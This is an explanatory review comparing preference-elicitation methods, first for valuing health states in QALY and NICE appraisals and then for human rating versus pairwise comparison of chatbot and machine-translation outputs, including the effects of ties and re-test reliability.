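Several studies suggest that trade-off values fit people's own preferences better than gamble values do. The traditional explanation can't account for this, because if the value of distant years were the only problem, the trade-off, which makes a strict assumption about those years, could not fit better than the gamble, which makes none. Bleichrodt's account can also explain this finding, if the errors in the trade-off push in opposite directions and roughly cancel. An analyst who adjusted trade-off values only for the lower value of distant years would then remove the one influence that holds them down,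 and could make them less accurate.

The account's weakness is that it predicts the direction of each error but not its size. Trade-off values can be too high or too low, so almost any trade-off result is compatible with it, and the gamble gives higher values only if its errors are larger. Bleichrodt offers a sharper test, in which an interviewer asks how many years with back pain match eight healthy years, instead of how many healthy years match ten years with back pain. The person now gains years and loses health, so loss aversion should lower the trade-off value, while scale compatibility should still raise it. Comparing the two versions would show which influence is stronger.

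Lipman and Pachur, in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, looked for signs of these influences in what people pay attention to. Their 167 British participants made gamble and trade-off choices online about living in a wheelchair or with depression, arthritis or diabetes. Each piece of information was hidden in a box that opened with a click, and the researchers timed how long each box stayed open. The gamble again gave a higher average value than the trade-off for all four conditions, by 0.02 to 0.05. For depression, the averages were 0.56 and 0.51.

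In trade-offs, people spent slightly more time looking at years than at health states. In gambles, they spent more time on each box about health or probability than on each box about years. People who gave years a larger share of their attention in the trade-off had slightly higher trade-off values (a correlation of 0.14), and people who gave probabilities a larger share in the gamble had slightly higher gamble values (0.08). Scale compatibility predicts the first result, but it can push gamble values either way, so the second is no evidence for or against it. Both correlations are very weak, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Higher trade-off values could also be the cause of the extra attention, since people who hate to give up years have good reason to look at them for longer.

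### Are ratings really the lowest?

Ratings usually give the lowest values and gambles the highest, but the position of ratings is much less secure. Bleichrodt and Johannesson had 172 Swedish and Dutch students rate six health states from immediate death to full health. Four of the states were the same for everyone, and the other two came in two versions. One of the shared states, with frequent light to moderate pain and some lost leisure, had an average rating of 0.62 when three of the other states were better and 0.71 when only two were. The same students' gamble values for that state, 0.89 and 0.85 respectively, did not differ significantly.

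The three shared states that kept the same rank in both versions got nearly the same ratings. Students seem to have spread the states along the line partly by rank, so each rating depended on how many better states were on the page. The results of any single study that compares ratings with another method therefore also reflect which states the researchers chose.

Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin used this problem to design a test in *Health Utility Bias* (2010). If the other states rated alongside a health state raise its rating in some studies and lower it in others, those errors should shrink in an average over many studies. Probability weighting and loss aversion bias gamble values in the same direction every time, so their effect should remain. The researchers collected 27 studies in which the same people had rated the same states and also valued them by gamble, trade-off or both. They measured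 each gap between methods in standard deviations of the differences between people's two answers.

| Comparison | Studies | People | Average gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating minus trade-off | 19 | 2,206 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Rating minus gamble | 16 | 1,318 | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.19) |
| Rating minus gamble, after correction | 16 | 1,318 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

Ratings gave clearly lower values than gambles but no lower than trade-offs, so the results only partly match the usual order of gambles highest, trade-offs next and ratings lowest. The correction in the last row adjusts gamble answers for probability weighting, loss aversion and the framing of the question. It is a large correction, lowering an answer of 0.70 to 0.42. Adjusting for probability weighting alone left a gap of −0.09.

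Doctor and colleagues take the results as a sign that the errors in trade-offs largely cancel. That conclusion assumes that ratings have no consistent error of their own, and the researchers admit they can't rule one out. If people tend to rate all poor health too low, for example, then trade-offs that match the ratings on average are too low as well. Only seven of the 27 studies used all three methods, so the two comparisons also rest on partly different people and health states. An average gap of zero does not make ratings and trade-offs interchangeable, since Krabbe's experiment, one of the 19 studies, had a gap of 25 points.

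### What a gap does to a decision

Suppose a treatment costs £70,000 and restores someone to full health for ten years. Another costs the same and gives someone with the same condition five more years of life without improving their health. Suppose also that three methods value the condition at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55, which are made-up figures in the usual order.

| Method | Value of the condition | Cure: QALYs gained | Cure: cost per QALY | Five more years: QALYs gained | Five more years: cost per QALY |
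|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.80 | 2.0 | £35,000 | 4.0 | £17,500 |
| Trade-off | 0.70 | 3.0 | £23,333 | 3.5 | £20,000 |
| Rating | 0.55 | 4.5 | £15,556 | 2.75 | £25,455 |

A health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would fund the cure using the rating or trade-off value, but not the gamble value. The ranking of the treatments also depends on the method: the cure costs less per QALY than extra years of life with the rating, but more with the gamble and the trade-off. The ranking changes because a lower value for life with a condition increases the QALYs gained by curing it and reduces the QALYs gained by extending life with it.

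A small gap between methods matters most for mild conditions, because a cure can add only the health that the condition takes away. Lowering a condition's value by 0.04, which is close to Krabbe's average difference between the standard gamble and the time trade-off, reduces the cure's cost per QALY by 17% if the value falls from 0.80 to 0.76, but by only 7% if it falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

A recent change in Britain produced this pattern on real medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments offer the public health service value for money. It uses a value set, a formula that converts EQ-5D answers into values on a scale from full health down to dead and below. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with a new value set. Total QALYs rose in every appraisal, for both the medicine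 and the treatment it was compared with. Cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life. Results were mixed for medicines that lengthen life in those other conditions, with a median fall of 9%.

The newer value set uses a more detailed questionnaire, public views collected about thirty years later, and better interviewing and statistical techniques, so the recalculation doesn't isolate the effect of the method. It does confirm that changing the values helps some kinds of treatment and hurts others.

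### A shared protocol instead of a proof

No experiment has shown which method gives the right values, and by the 1990s some researchers had stopped trying to choose one on theoretical grounds. Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1996), in *Valuing health states*, argued that the gamble and the trade-off both make assumptions too strict for either to be a perfect measure, and that the choice should depend on how well they work in practice. They tested each method with specially made boards and with booklets that people filled in by themselves. The trade-off with boards outperformed the gamble with boards. Both booklet versions seemed open to framing effects, so a protocol has to specify the materials as well as the question.

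Health agencies have since settled on common protocols. NICE prefers the EQ-5D for adults so that its evaluations are consistent. It wants values from a representative sample of the British public, collected with a choice-based method, which rules out ratings. Other countries have their own value sets because views of ill health differ between cultures.

The current version of the questionnaire has five levels on each of five dimensions, which makes 3,125 possible states. Interviewers ask about a small selection of these, and a statistical model estimates values for the rest. For a value set for England published in 2018, nearly 1,000 people each answered ten time trade-off questions and made seven choices between pairs of states. A single model combined both kinds of answer, on the assumption that they reflect the same values. NICE decided against using the value set after independent reviewers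 raised concerns about the data and the modelling. For years afterwards, British analysts converted answers from the new questionnaire so that they could apply the old questionnaire's value set, which came from interviews in the early 1990s.

The replacement uses one protocol. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, planned 1,200 interviews covering 102 health states, 86 of them from an international protocol. They chose the composite time trade-off, which has a separate question for states that people consider worse than death. In that question, people compare a shorter life in full health with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. Someone who finds six healthy years just as good would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state is worth −4/10, or −0.4.

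*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (March 2026) gives relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and usual activities than the old British value set did, while the worst possible state has a similar value. An independent team checked the data at set points during the study and tested whether the model was reproducible. These checks guard against careless interviews and faulty statistics, but they can't show whether loss aversion or the low value people place on distant years has distorted the trade-offs, because both would affect careful answers too.

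NICE had adopted the new values by the end of August 2026. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a comment from the British drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some medicines, especially those that improve life without extending it. NICE has also raised the cost per QALY it will accept (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), which will lessen the effect on some of these patients.

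A common protocol ensures that two medicines for the same condition are assessed with the same values, and it stops a company from choosing the method that most favours its product. But errors shared by all assessments do not cancel out when NICE compares a cure with a treatment that prolongs life. If trade-off values are too high, NICE will consistently undervalue the cure and overvalue the extra years.

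## Do ratings and comparisons of the same AI outputs agree?

Bansal and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers agree. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote several responses to each of thousands of instructions, and Mechanical Turk workers judged 500 pairs of these responses. Some workers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Others read the pairs and either picked the better response or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the team combined three of their answers by averaging the ratings and taking the majority vote for comparisons.

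If one response had a higher combined rating, the team counted it as the one raters preferred. The table shows the percentage of all pairs that had each combination of verdicts.

| | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison: equal** | 13.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| **Comparison: response 1** | 12.4 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| **Comparison: response 2** | 15.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 37.1 |
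| **Total** | 40.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one protocol gave a tie and the other a winner. True reversals, with a different winner under each protocol, made up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third (34%) of the pairs that had a winner under both. Unrelated answers with the same totals would match 33% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is very low:

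$$\kappa=\frac{0.406-0.331}{1-0.331}\approx 0.11$$

Leaving out every pair with a tie raises kappa to 0.32. (The paper's text puts disagreement at 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI judge, but its tables show the opposite.)

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties, which the design encouraged more in the ratings than in the comparisons. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and many were 7, the maximum, which left little room to separate two good responses. The team said it combined three ratings by rounding their average to a whole number, which would turn averages of 5.67 and 6.33 into a tie. On the comparison form, people were told to use the "equal" option sparingly.

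### Different people or different questions?

In this experiment, 13 people did all the rating and 13 others did all the comparing, so the mismatches don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Some may only be due to different tastes in the two groups.

The paper's closest benchmark for agreement between different people under one protocol is 62.7%, for how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three other people's. That looks much better than 40.6%, but the team calculated it differently, giving half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, the agreement between ratings and comparisons becomes

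$$40.6\%+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 45.0\%=63.1\%$$

Switching from comparisons to ratings reduced agreement about as much as switching to another person. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because two groups of three should agree more often than one person and a group of three. Neither figure is high, given that unrelated answers would score 56% under this rule with the totals in the table.

The pairs were also hard to judge because both responses came from the same model. The two responses' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when ratings and comparisons gave the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they gave different winners. People also split their votes more evenly on the pairs with different winners.

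Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other sets of three annotators, and the disagreement rate varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6%. This is less reassuring than it seems because only four people judged each item, so any two sets of three had at least two people in common.

The AI judge's results are some evidence that different tastes don't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did both tasks for about 42,000 pairs, and its ratings agreed with its comparisons on 42.0% of them. When both favored one response over the other, they favored different responses 38% of the time. But the team recorded a comparison as "equal" whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses, so some of the ties reflect inconsistency rather than a judgment that the responses were equally good.

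In a further test, people used the same 1 to 7 scale but saw both responses in a pair together. The rankings from these ratings disagreed with those from the single ratings on 58% of the 500 pairs, almost as often as the comparisons did. Bansal and colleagues think that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses. But single ratings may also be so noisy that any second round of judgments would disagree with them about this often. A second round of single ratings by new people would help to tell which explanation is right.

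Other studies suggest that noise in single ratings is a serious problem. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned annotators to either score or compare chatbot responses to people's worries about vaccines. Annotators agreed on 57.3% of comparisons but only 44.2% of scores. Scores also produced more than twice as many ties, which explains part of the difference.

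*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) used a forced choice, which doesn't allow ties. The researchers selected pairs in which earlier participants had given higher ratings to the response that took account of the user's unstated meaning. New participants chose that response in 196 of 290 cases (68%). The reversal rate of 32% is close to the one in Bansal's table, and in both studies different people did each task. Some disagreement was likely, because the researchers selected the pairs after seeing the ratings, and high ratings are often partly due to chance.

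### What annotators said

For 50 of the instructions, Bansal and colleagues asked new annotators to explain their answers. One instruction called for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the names PersonX and PersonY once each. Both responses broke these rules. Raters mostly wrote about these failures, and gave the first response a 4 and the second, longer one a 2. Annotators who compared the responses preferred the second by two votes to one. One of them wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Since neither response followed the instruction, the annotators comparing them may have looked for another way to choose.

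On another instruction, both responses were decent and received ratings of 6 and 7. Raters explained what was good about each one. The people who compared them focused on small differences and chose the response rated 6, again by two votes to one.

These explanations suggest that people notice different things in the two tasks, but they don't establish that the weight people give each attribute changes in a consistent way. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser responses higher and favor accuracy when comparing. In the fill-in-the-blank example, however, the raters penalized the dense response for breaking the rules, and most people who compared the responses chose it.

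### A dataset where the two nearly match

HelpSteer2-Preference reports much closer agreement. Wang and colleagues subtracted one response's helpfulness rating from the other's and found a correlation of 0.90 between this difference and the graded preference. For about 93% of the strongest preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The contrast with Bansal's experiment remains when we measure its agreement as a correlation instead of a percentage. If we code each verdict in Bansal's table as −1 for the first response, 0 for a tie and 1 for the second, the correlation is only about 0.20. Finer grades would probably raise it somewhat. The two studies also differed in almost every part of their design.

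| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A separate group for each task | The same people for both tasks |
| What raters saw | One response | Both responses |
| Order of tasks | Unconnected | Ratings first, then a preference, in one sitting |
| Comparison answers | Two winners or "equal" | Six grades with no "equal" |
| Answers combined | Three chosen at random from four | The three most similar of up to five |
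| Pairs with widely split opinions | Kept | Removed |

Differences in who answered, what they saw and when they answered would each make the two protocols agree more in HelpSteer2-Preference. An annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 already favors the first when the preference question appears, and choosing the second would contradict ratings given moments earlier. Because both responses were on the screen, the ratings were also partly comparisons.

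Data cleaning mattered too. Agreement between annotators on the raw preferences, measured by a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar answers and dropping the 10% of tasks with widely split opinions raised it to 0.843. Wang and colleagues had therefore removed much of the disagreement before calculating the correlation of 0.90. With so many differences at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

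Even in this dataset, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had an overall preference for one response. About 27% of all pairs had equal ratings, so pairs with equal ratings but a preference make up 12% of the dataset. Another 7.4% had unequal ratings but no overall preference, probably because individual annotators' grades canceled out. Altogether, about a fifth of pairs had a winner under only one protocol, compared with 45% in Bansal's experiment. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences can distinguish responses that get the same rating on a five-point scale.

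People's ratings and choices can also be consistent within one session when they see the responses one after another. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had participants rate two chatbot answers from 1 to 100, then pick one or declare a tie. Among people who read the answers, the two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points when they picked a winner and 3.3 points when they declared a tie. People clearly tended to declare a tie after giving similar ratings, but the averages don't show how often someone picked the answer they had rated lower.

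The same participants agreed poorly with one another. Only about 24% of the variation in individual ratings of written answers came from the answers themselves, and reaching a reliability of 0.74 required averaging ratings from about nine people per answer. Another group heard the same answers read aloud by a synthetic voice. The average ratings of readers and listeners favored the same answer on 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance, although agreement was higher when the answers' ratings were further apart. One person's consistent answers in one sitting therefore poorly predict what another group will prefer under different conditions.

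### The same translators under three protocols

Machine translation provides a cleaner test, because researchers have had the same experts judge the same outputs in several ways. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, studied translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. The same three professional translators judged each translation under three protocols:

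- Single error marking: the translator sees one translation and marks its errors. A minor error usually costs 1 point and a major error 5.
- Side-by-side error marking: the translator marks errors in the same way but sees two translations at once.
- Graded comparison: the translator sees two translations and judges whether one is better, much better or about the same, without marking errors.

The researchers measured agreement among the translators with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two people. A value of 0 means the translators agreed no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

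| | Single error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Graded comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Translators agreed with each other only slightly more when they saw both translations, except when they marked errors in German. The protocols also produced different verdicts on many individual passages. Single error marking and graded comparison produced the same verdict on 57% of Chinese-English pairs and 54% of English-German pairs. The other combinations of protocols did so on 62% to 65%.

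Ties can't explain all of the disagreement. In Chinese-English, single error marking gave ties on 7% of pairs and graded comparison on 19%, so at most 26% of pairs were tied under only one method. But the verdicts differed on 43% of pairs, so the preferred translation switched on at least 17%. The same calculation gives at least 23% for English-German. The same people gave both verdicts, so the disagreement can't come from differences in taste between two groups. But the translators may have been inconsistent or changed their standards, since they did the single error marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

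Song and colleagues found that translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together than when they saw one at a time. When a translator marked an error in wording that both translations shared, they marked it the same way in both only 24% of the time in Chinese-English and 40% in English-German if they saw one translation at a time. If they saw both together, the rates were 67% and 78%. Marking a shared error in only one translation makes the two appear to differ where they are the same.

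This also explains why single error marking produced the fewest ties, whereas single ratings produced the most in Bansal's experiment. A rounded rating has only seven possible values, but penalty points can add up to many different totals, so a single overlooked error is enough to break a tie. A protocol with few ties therefore isn't necessarily better at detecting real differences.

Most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers averaged the scores for whole translation systems. They compared ten pairs of systems, chosen because the two systems in each pair scored about the same on an automatic measure. All three protocols agreed on which system was better in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, graded comparison favored a different system from the two error-marking protocols, but by a margin that could easily be chance. One system appeared in two pairs and received almost the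 same side-by-side error score in both.

The protocols agreed less about whether the difference between two systems was statistically significant. For five of the ten pairs, it was significant at the usual 5% level under at least one protocol but not under all three. The choice of protocol would usually not matter to a developer who only wanted to know which system scored higher, but it would often change the decision of one who planned to switch systems only after a significant result.

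### Single outputs and whole systems

Earlier studies of automatic summaries had found the same contrast between single outputs and whole systems. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), people either rated summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked five summaries of the same article, in separate tests for coherence and repetition. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings from 1 to 5 with best-worst selection on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

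Both teams measured how well annotators agreed on individual summaries. They also split the annotations into two independent halves and correlated the system scores from the two halves.

| What people judged | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, rankings | System correlation, ratings | System correlation, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
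| Factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

People often disagreed about individual summaries, but the system scores were usually stable, and they were similar across protocols. In Steen and Markert's study, ratings and rankings put the systems in the same order for repetition. For coherence, only two adjacent systems swapped places, and the difference between them was not significant under either protocol.

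Rankings were more reliable than ratings for coherence, where the summaries varied widely. Ratings were more reliable for repetition, probably because most summaries contained none, so people who had to rank them without ties were choosing almost arbitrarily.

System scores were unstable on CNN/DailyMail, where the four systems' average ratings ranged from 3.86 to 4.02, a difference of only 0.16 points. When Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat their annotations after a week, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points. The same rating scale gave stable results on XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43.

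Wide gaps between outputs can also make ratings and comparisons of single outputs agree. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people which of two captions fitted its image better. In all ten pairs, the majority chose the caption with the higher existing rating. The sample was tiny, and some pairs were easy, including one with average ratings of 1.5 and 3.75.

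### When averaging doesn't help

Averaging removes random errors, but it can't remove a consistent advantage that a protocol gives to one kind of output. A possible example comes from WMT, an annual conference that compares machine translation systems. Song and colleagues recount that WMT moved from five-point scales to rankings of five translations in 2007 because annotators agreed more often on rankings. The 2016 campaign used scores from 0 to 100, which are reliable when each item has at least 15 judgments. As machine translation improved, this method began to score high-quality human translations below machine output, and in 2021 WMT introduced error marking by experts.

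A newer experiment suggests that the number of translations people see at once may affect how human translations score against machine translations. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators mark errors in English-Japanese translations and score each one from 0 to 100. The translators saw one to four translations at a time. Each document had nine machine translations and one human translation. The table shows some of the average scores.

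| Source of translation | One at a time | Three at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Command A | 76.5 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Human | 75.5 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

Of the 45 pairs among the ten sources, 41 had the same order whether translators saw one translation or three. But the human translation ranked fifth when shown alone and third in groups of three, going from 0.6 points below Claude 4 to 2.4 points above it. Gemini led Claude 4 by 4.3 points in both cases.

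The change in the human translation's rank could still be chance, because rankings from random parts of the data differed from the full ranking by about as much, even under the same protocol. Zouhar and colleagues also found that showing stronger translations alongside a translation lowered its score by only about half a point on average, so they consider the effects of context negligible. But that average covers all the sources, so the effect on human translations could be larger.

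A simple model separates the two kinds of error. Suppose system A is truly better than system B by δ points per output. Over *n* outputs, protocol *p* will measure a lead of

$$D_p=\delta+b_p+e_p$$

where *b* is any consistent advantage that the protocol gives to A, and *e* is the average of the random errors. If the random error for one output has a standard deviation of σ, then *e* has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Collecting four times as many outputs halves *e* but leaves *b* unchanged.

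Suppose A's true lead is 2 points and σ is 20 points. A protocol with no consistent bias ranks A first 54% of the time with one output, 84% with 100 outputs, and 99.9% with 1,000. A second protocol, biased toward B by 3 points, ranks B first 52% of the time with one output, so the two protocols seem equally uninformative. With 1,000 outputs, the second protocol ranks B first 94% of the time, so the two now disagree consistently rather than at random.

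Weighting attributes differently can create this kind of bias. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings of modern translation systems differ across protocols and measures, and attributes this to compressing several qualities into one score. Such contradictions are most likely among the best systems, because they are close enough in quality for a small bias to change their order.

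Two protocols can also rank systems the same way and still produce different training data. A leaderboard averages thousands of judgments into one score per system, but a reward model is trained on verdicts on individual pairs. In Song's experiment, protocols that almost always agreed on the better system still gave different verdicts on more than a third of individual passages.

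## What changes when annotators must pick a winner, or answer twice?

Much of the disagreement over single outputs could arise because one protocol allows "equal" while another forbids it, or because the same person answers the same question differently on another day. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most mismatches were between a tie and a winner. The same pattern appears within a single protocol. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Among the five annotators whose answers the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a winner. When two of them both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

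### The case for and against forcing a choice

People differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), one rater called no ties in 50 comparisons and another called 15. A forced choice removes this difference. It also stops people from using "equal" to avoid careful reading, which was NVIDIA's reason for adopting it. In health research, *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* similarly points out that someone who declines both options reveals nothing about how they weigh one attribute against another.

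Forced choices can also reveal a weak preference if enough people judge the pair. If each person has a 57% chance of picking the better of two similar answers, a majority of 100 people will pick it about nine times in ten. But developers often collect only a few judgments per pair. In this example, a single judgment has a 43% chance of favoring the worse answer, and it is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

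Forcing a choice does more harm when people break ties by something other than quality. In Erlandsson and colleagues' experiment, most people who had valued female and male patients equally chose the female patients when they had to pick. Annotators may use length or order in the same way. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher ratings and slightly favored whichever answer came second. Researchers can cancel the effect of order by varying it between annotators, but they can't do the same for length. If annotators decide close comparisons by length, a reward model trained on their choices will give length more weight than people do.

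Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested how near-ties affect training. A translation model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. When the team added near-ties to the training data with the higher-scoring translation labeled as the winner, the model translated worse than one trained only on clear pairs. Labeling them as ties, with a training formula that allows ties, avoided this drop in quality. Ties that people report might have different effects, since they don't always mean that two answers are close in quality.

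### Two ways to model a tie

Chen and colleagues used two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Write λ for *e* raised to the power of an answer's value. In the Davidson model,

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

In the Rao-Kupper model,

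$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(B \succ A)=\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In both models, a higher ν means more ties.

Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't detect very small differences, so they answer "equal" whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Davidson started from the principle that adding an "equal" option should leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged.

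Suppose the Plain answer about leap years is worth 0.85 more than the Lively one, so that it wins 70% of forced choices. Suppose also, as Chen and colleagues did, that two equally good answers tie half the time. That tie rate sets ν to 1 in the Davidson model and 3 in the Rao-Kupper model.

| | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| "Plain is better" | 36.6% | 43.8% |
| "Equal" | 47.8% | 43.7% |
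| "Lively is better" | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Plain's share if the developer deletes ties | 70% | 78% |
| Plain's share if a tie counts as half a win | 60% | 66% |

Deleting the ties recovers the true gap of 0.85 if the Davidson model is right, but inflates it to 1.26 if the Rao-Kupper model is right. Counting a tie as half a win makes the gap too small under both models: 0.43 under Davidson and 0.65 under Rao-Kupper. Asking the people who called a tie to pick a winner anyway could help decide between the models. About 70% of them should choose Plain under the Davidson model, but only 60% under the Rao-Kupper model.

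Both models treat a tie as a sign that two answers are close in value. Votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) partly support this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found more ties between closely matched AI models, and the tie rate had a correlation of −0.58 with the leading model's margin. Deleting ties made some close contests look less close, but telling those models apart took thousands of votes however the researchers counted ties.

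How often annotators declare a tie also depends on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. A strong model and a weak one can both say how many days there are in a leap year, so a tie on that question reveals little about either. When the researchers ignored ties in updating the models' ratings, the ratings predicted votes 1–3% more accurately. Leaderboards that model ties should therefore let the tie rate vary by question.

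### When people can decline both options

Health economists have compared choices with and without an opt-out. The opt-out is usually "neither", which is closer to "both bad" on Arena than to "equal". Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, gave 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes nine choices between lifestyle programs with an opt-out and nine without one. About 21% opted out every time they could. Only the forced choices could show how these people weighed the programs' features, but a choice between two programs that someone would refuse is hard to interpret.

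Evidence is mixed on whether the extra option changes the remaining choices. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* found that attribute weights were similar in forced and unforced choices, with no significant differences. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a paper on consumer decisions, argues that a no-choice option can alter what people choose even if nobody selects it. This could happen if the option makes people consider whether each product is acceptable as well as which is better. A "both bad" button might similarly make annotators look harder for factual errors, but neither paper tested AI outputs.

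A compromise is to ask two questions. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends a dual-response design, in which people first make a forced choice and then say whether they would rather decline. For chatbot answers, the second question could be whether the difference matters. This would provide both kinds of data after a single reading, although someone who has just picked a winner may be reluctant to call the difference trivial.

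### Asking the same person again

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested how consistently people rate and compare translations when asked twice. Sixteen students rated translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs, with "no preference" allowed. Each group saw 200 of the translations twice. The average alpha between a person's first and second answers was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement between different people was only about 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons.

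In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where only one reply drew on personal information about them. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
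| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Even if the 75 answers were independent, the margin of error would put the repeat rate anywhere from about 57% to 79%. People could answer "about the same", and the researchers counted a switch to that answer as a failure to repeat, so fewer than 32% of answers may have been outright reversals.

### A greeting worth 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. The team used text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (36%). One PRISM participant saw a chatbot answer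 "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

These percentages are not rates of self-contradiction, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses and the others may include real differences between the two responses. The paper's appendix also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity cut-off but a wider pool. That pool probably includes many different replies to the same message, because PRISM participants rated several models' replies to their opening message.

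In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were the same. The two ratings differed by 35 points on average, but the team had already excluded pairs that differed by less than 15. Nobody can calculate how often people changed their minds without the total number of exact repeats. The greeting's score may also have depended on which other replies were on the screen.

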